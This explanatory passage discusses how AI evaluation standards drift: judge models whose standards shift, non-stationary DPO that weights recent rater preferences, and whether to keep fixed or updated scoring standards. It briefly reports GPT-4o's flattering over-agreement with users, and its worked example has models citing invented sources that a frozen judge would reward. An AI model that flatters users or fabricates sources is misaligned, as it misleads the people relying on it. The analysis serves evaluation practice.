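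A judge's standard can also change while its version stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a way to tell whether the judge or the system it scores has changed. In one experiment, the same judge model received a harsher prompt that told it to pick the lower of two scores when in doubt. A company that wants a consistent standard therefore has to keep the instructions and settings fixed as well as the model. Guo advises evaluators to report the version they used and to check any cutoff against current human decisions whenever the version changes.

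### Giving recent preferences more weight

Some developers want a chatbot that follows people's preferences as they change. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. Standard DPO gives a choice made two years ago as much weight as one made yesterday. If people have changed their minds, it learns their older preference, because most of the data reflect it, and treats their recent choices as errors.

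*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) introduced non-stationary DPO, which gives older choices less weight. In simplified form, a choice made $t$ months ago gets the weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a choice from a year ago counts 28% as much as a new one. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than standard DPO when preferences had changed and equally well when they had not.

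Discounting old choices leaves less information to learn from. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same number of choices every month, two years of data are only about as informative as 16 months of equally weighted data. If raters have merely raised their threshold, the developer loses this information without gaining anything, because a higher threshold doesn't change which of two answers they prefer.

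The weights also depend only on when a choice was made, not on why people now choose differently. If a company's raters used to be mostly programmers and are now mostly students, the method will shift toward the students' preferences as if everyone had changed their mind. It will also adjust to a passing fashion for short answers as readily as to a growing ability to spot invented sources. Giving each group of raters a constant share of the weight would help when the mix of raters changes, but someone would still have to decide whether the fashion is worth following.

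### A fixed standard or a current one

Evaluators disagree about whether to keep a fixed standard or update it. A fixed standard lets them compare scores from different years, while an updated one reflects what people now need and have learned to notice. The choice can affect whether a new model looks better or worse than the old one.

Suppose 80 of every 100 answers from last year's model read well, but 10 of those 80 cite an invented source. For this year's model, 90 of every 100 answers read well, but 30 of those 90 cite an invented source. Only this year's raters check sources.

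| Standard | Last year's model | This year's model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's: the answer reads well | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| This year's: it reads well and its sources exist | 70% | 60% | −10 |

Comparing the published scores, 80% one year and 60% the next, exaggerates the decline because the two years used different standards. A frozen judge trained on last year's standard would show a 10-point improvement, because it would give the new model higher scores for its more convincing inventions. Subtracting the raters' drift would not solve the problem either, because the stricter standard lowers the old model's score by 10 points and the new model's by 30.

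Measuring progress requires judging both years' answers by the same standard, which can be the new one. If the company saved last year's answers, today's raters can judge them alongside the new ones to produce the bottom row of the table. This comparison is better when raters have learned to spot a real fault. However, past scores then change whenever the standard does. A company that announced 80% last year would have to explain why that score is now 70%, and a long series of scores would require new ratings of every old model.

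Collecting newer ratings may not prevent flattery. Zhang and colleagues cite GPT-4o's excessive agreement with users as an example of what can happen when developers optimize for feedback from one point in time. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts before the release, while the users who tried the update liked it. Newer ratings from the same kinds of users might have favored the flattery just as much. The problem was mainly whose judgments counted, so updating the standard helps only if the new judgments come from people who recognize flattery as a fault.

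The case for a fixed standard is strongest when people may have become used to something dangerous. If a safety team has stopped objecting to answers that give medical doses without warnings, its current standard is worse than its old one, and a reward model built on its latest ratings would train the next chatbot to leave the warnings out. A written limit or a frozen judge could preserve the stricter rule. A frozen judge would still miss dangers that nobody had recognized when it was built, so the team would also need current raters.

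When raters have simply come to expect more, neither the old standard nor the new one is wrong, and a company can report scores under both, as Chen and colleagues recommend for human scores. A company that uses automatic judges can similarly publish a frozen judge's score beside the judgments of current raters.

When the gap between the two scores grows, the company should read the answers on which they differ. In the example, those are the answers that read well but cite sources that don't exist, 10 from the old model and 30 from the new one.
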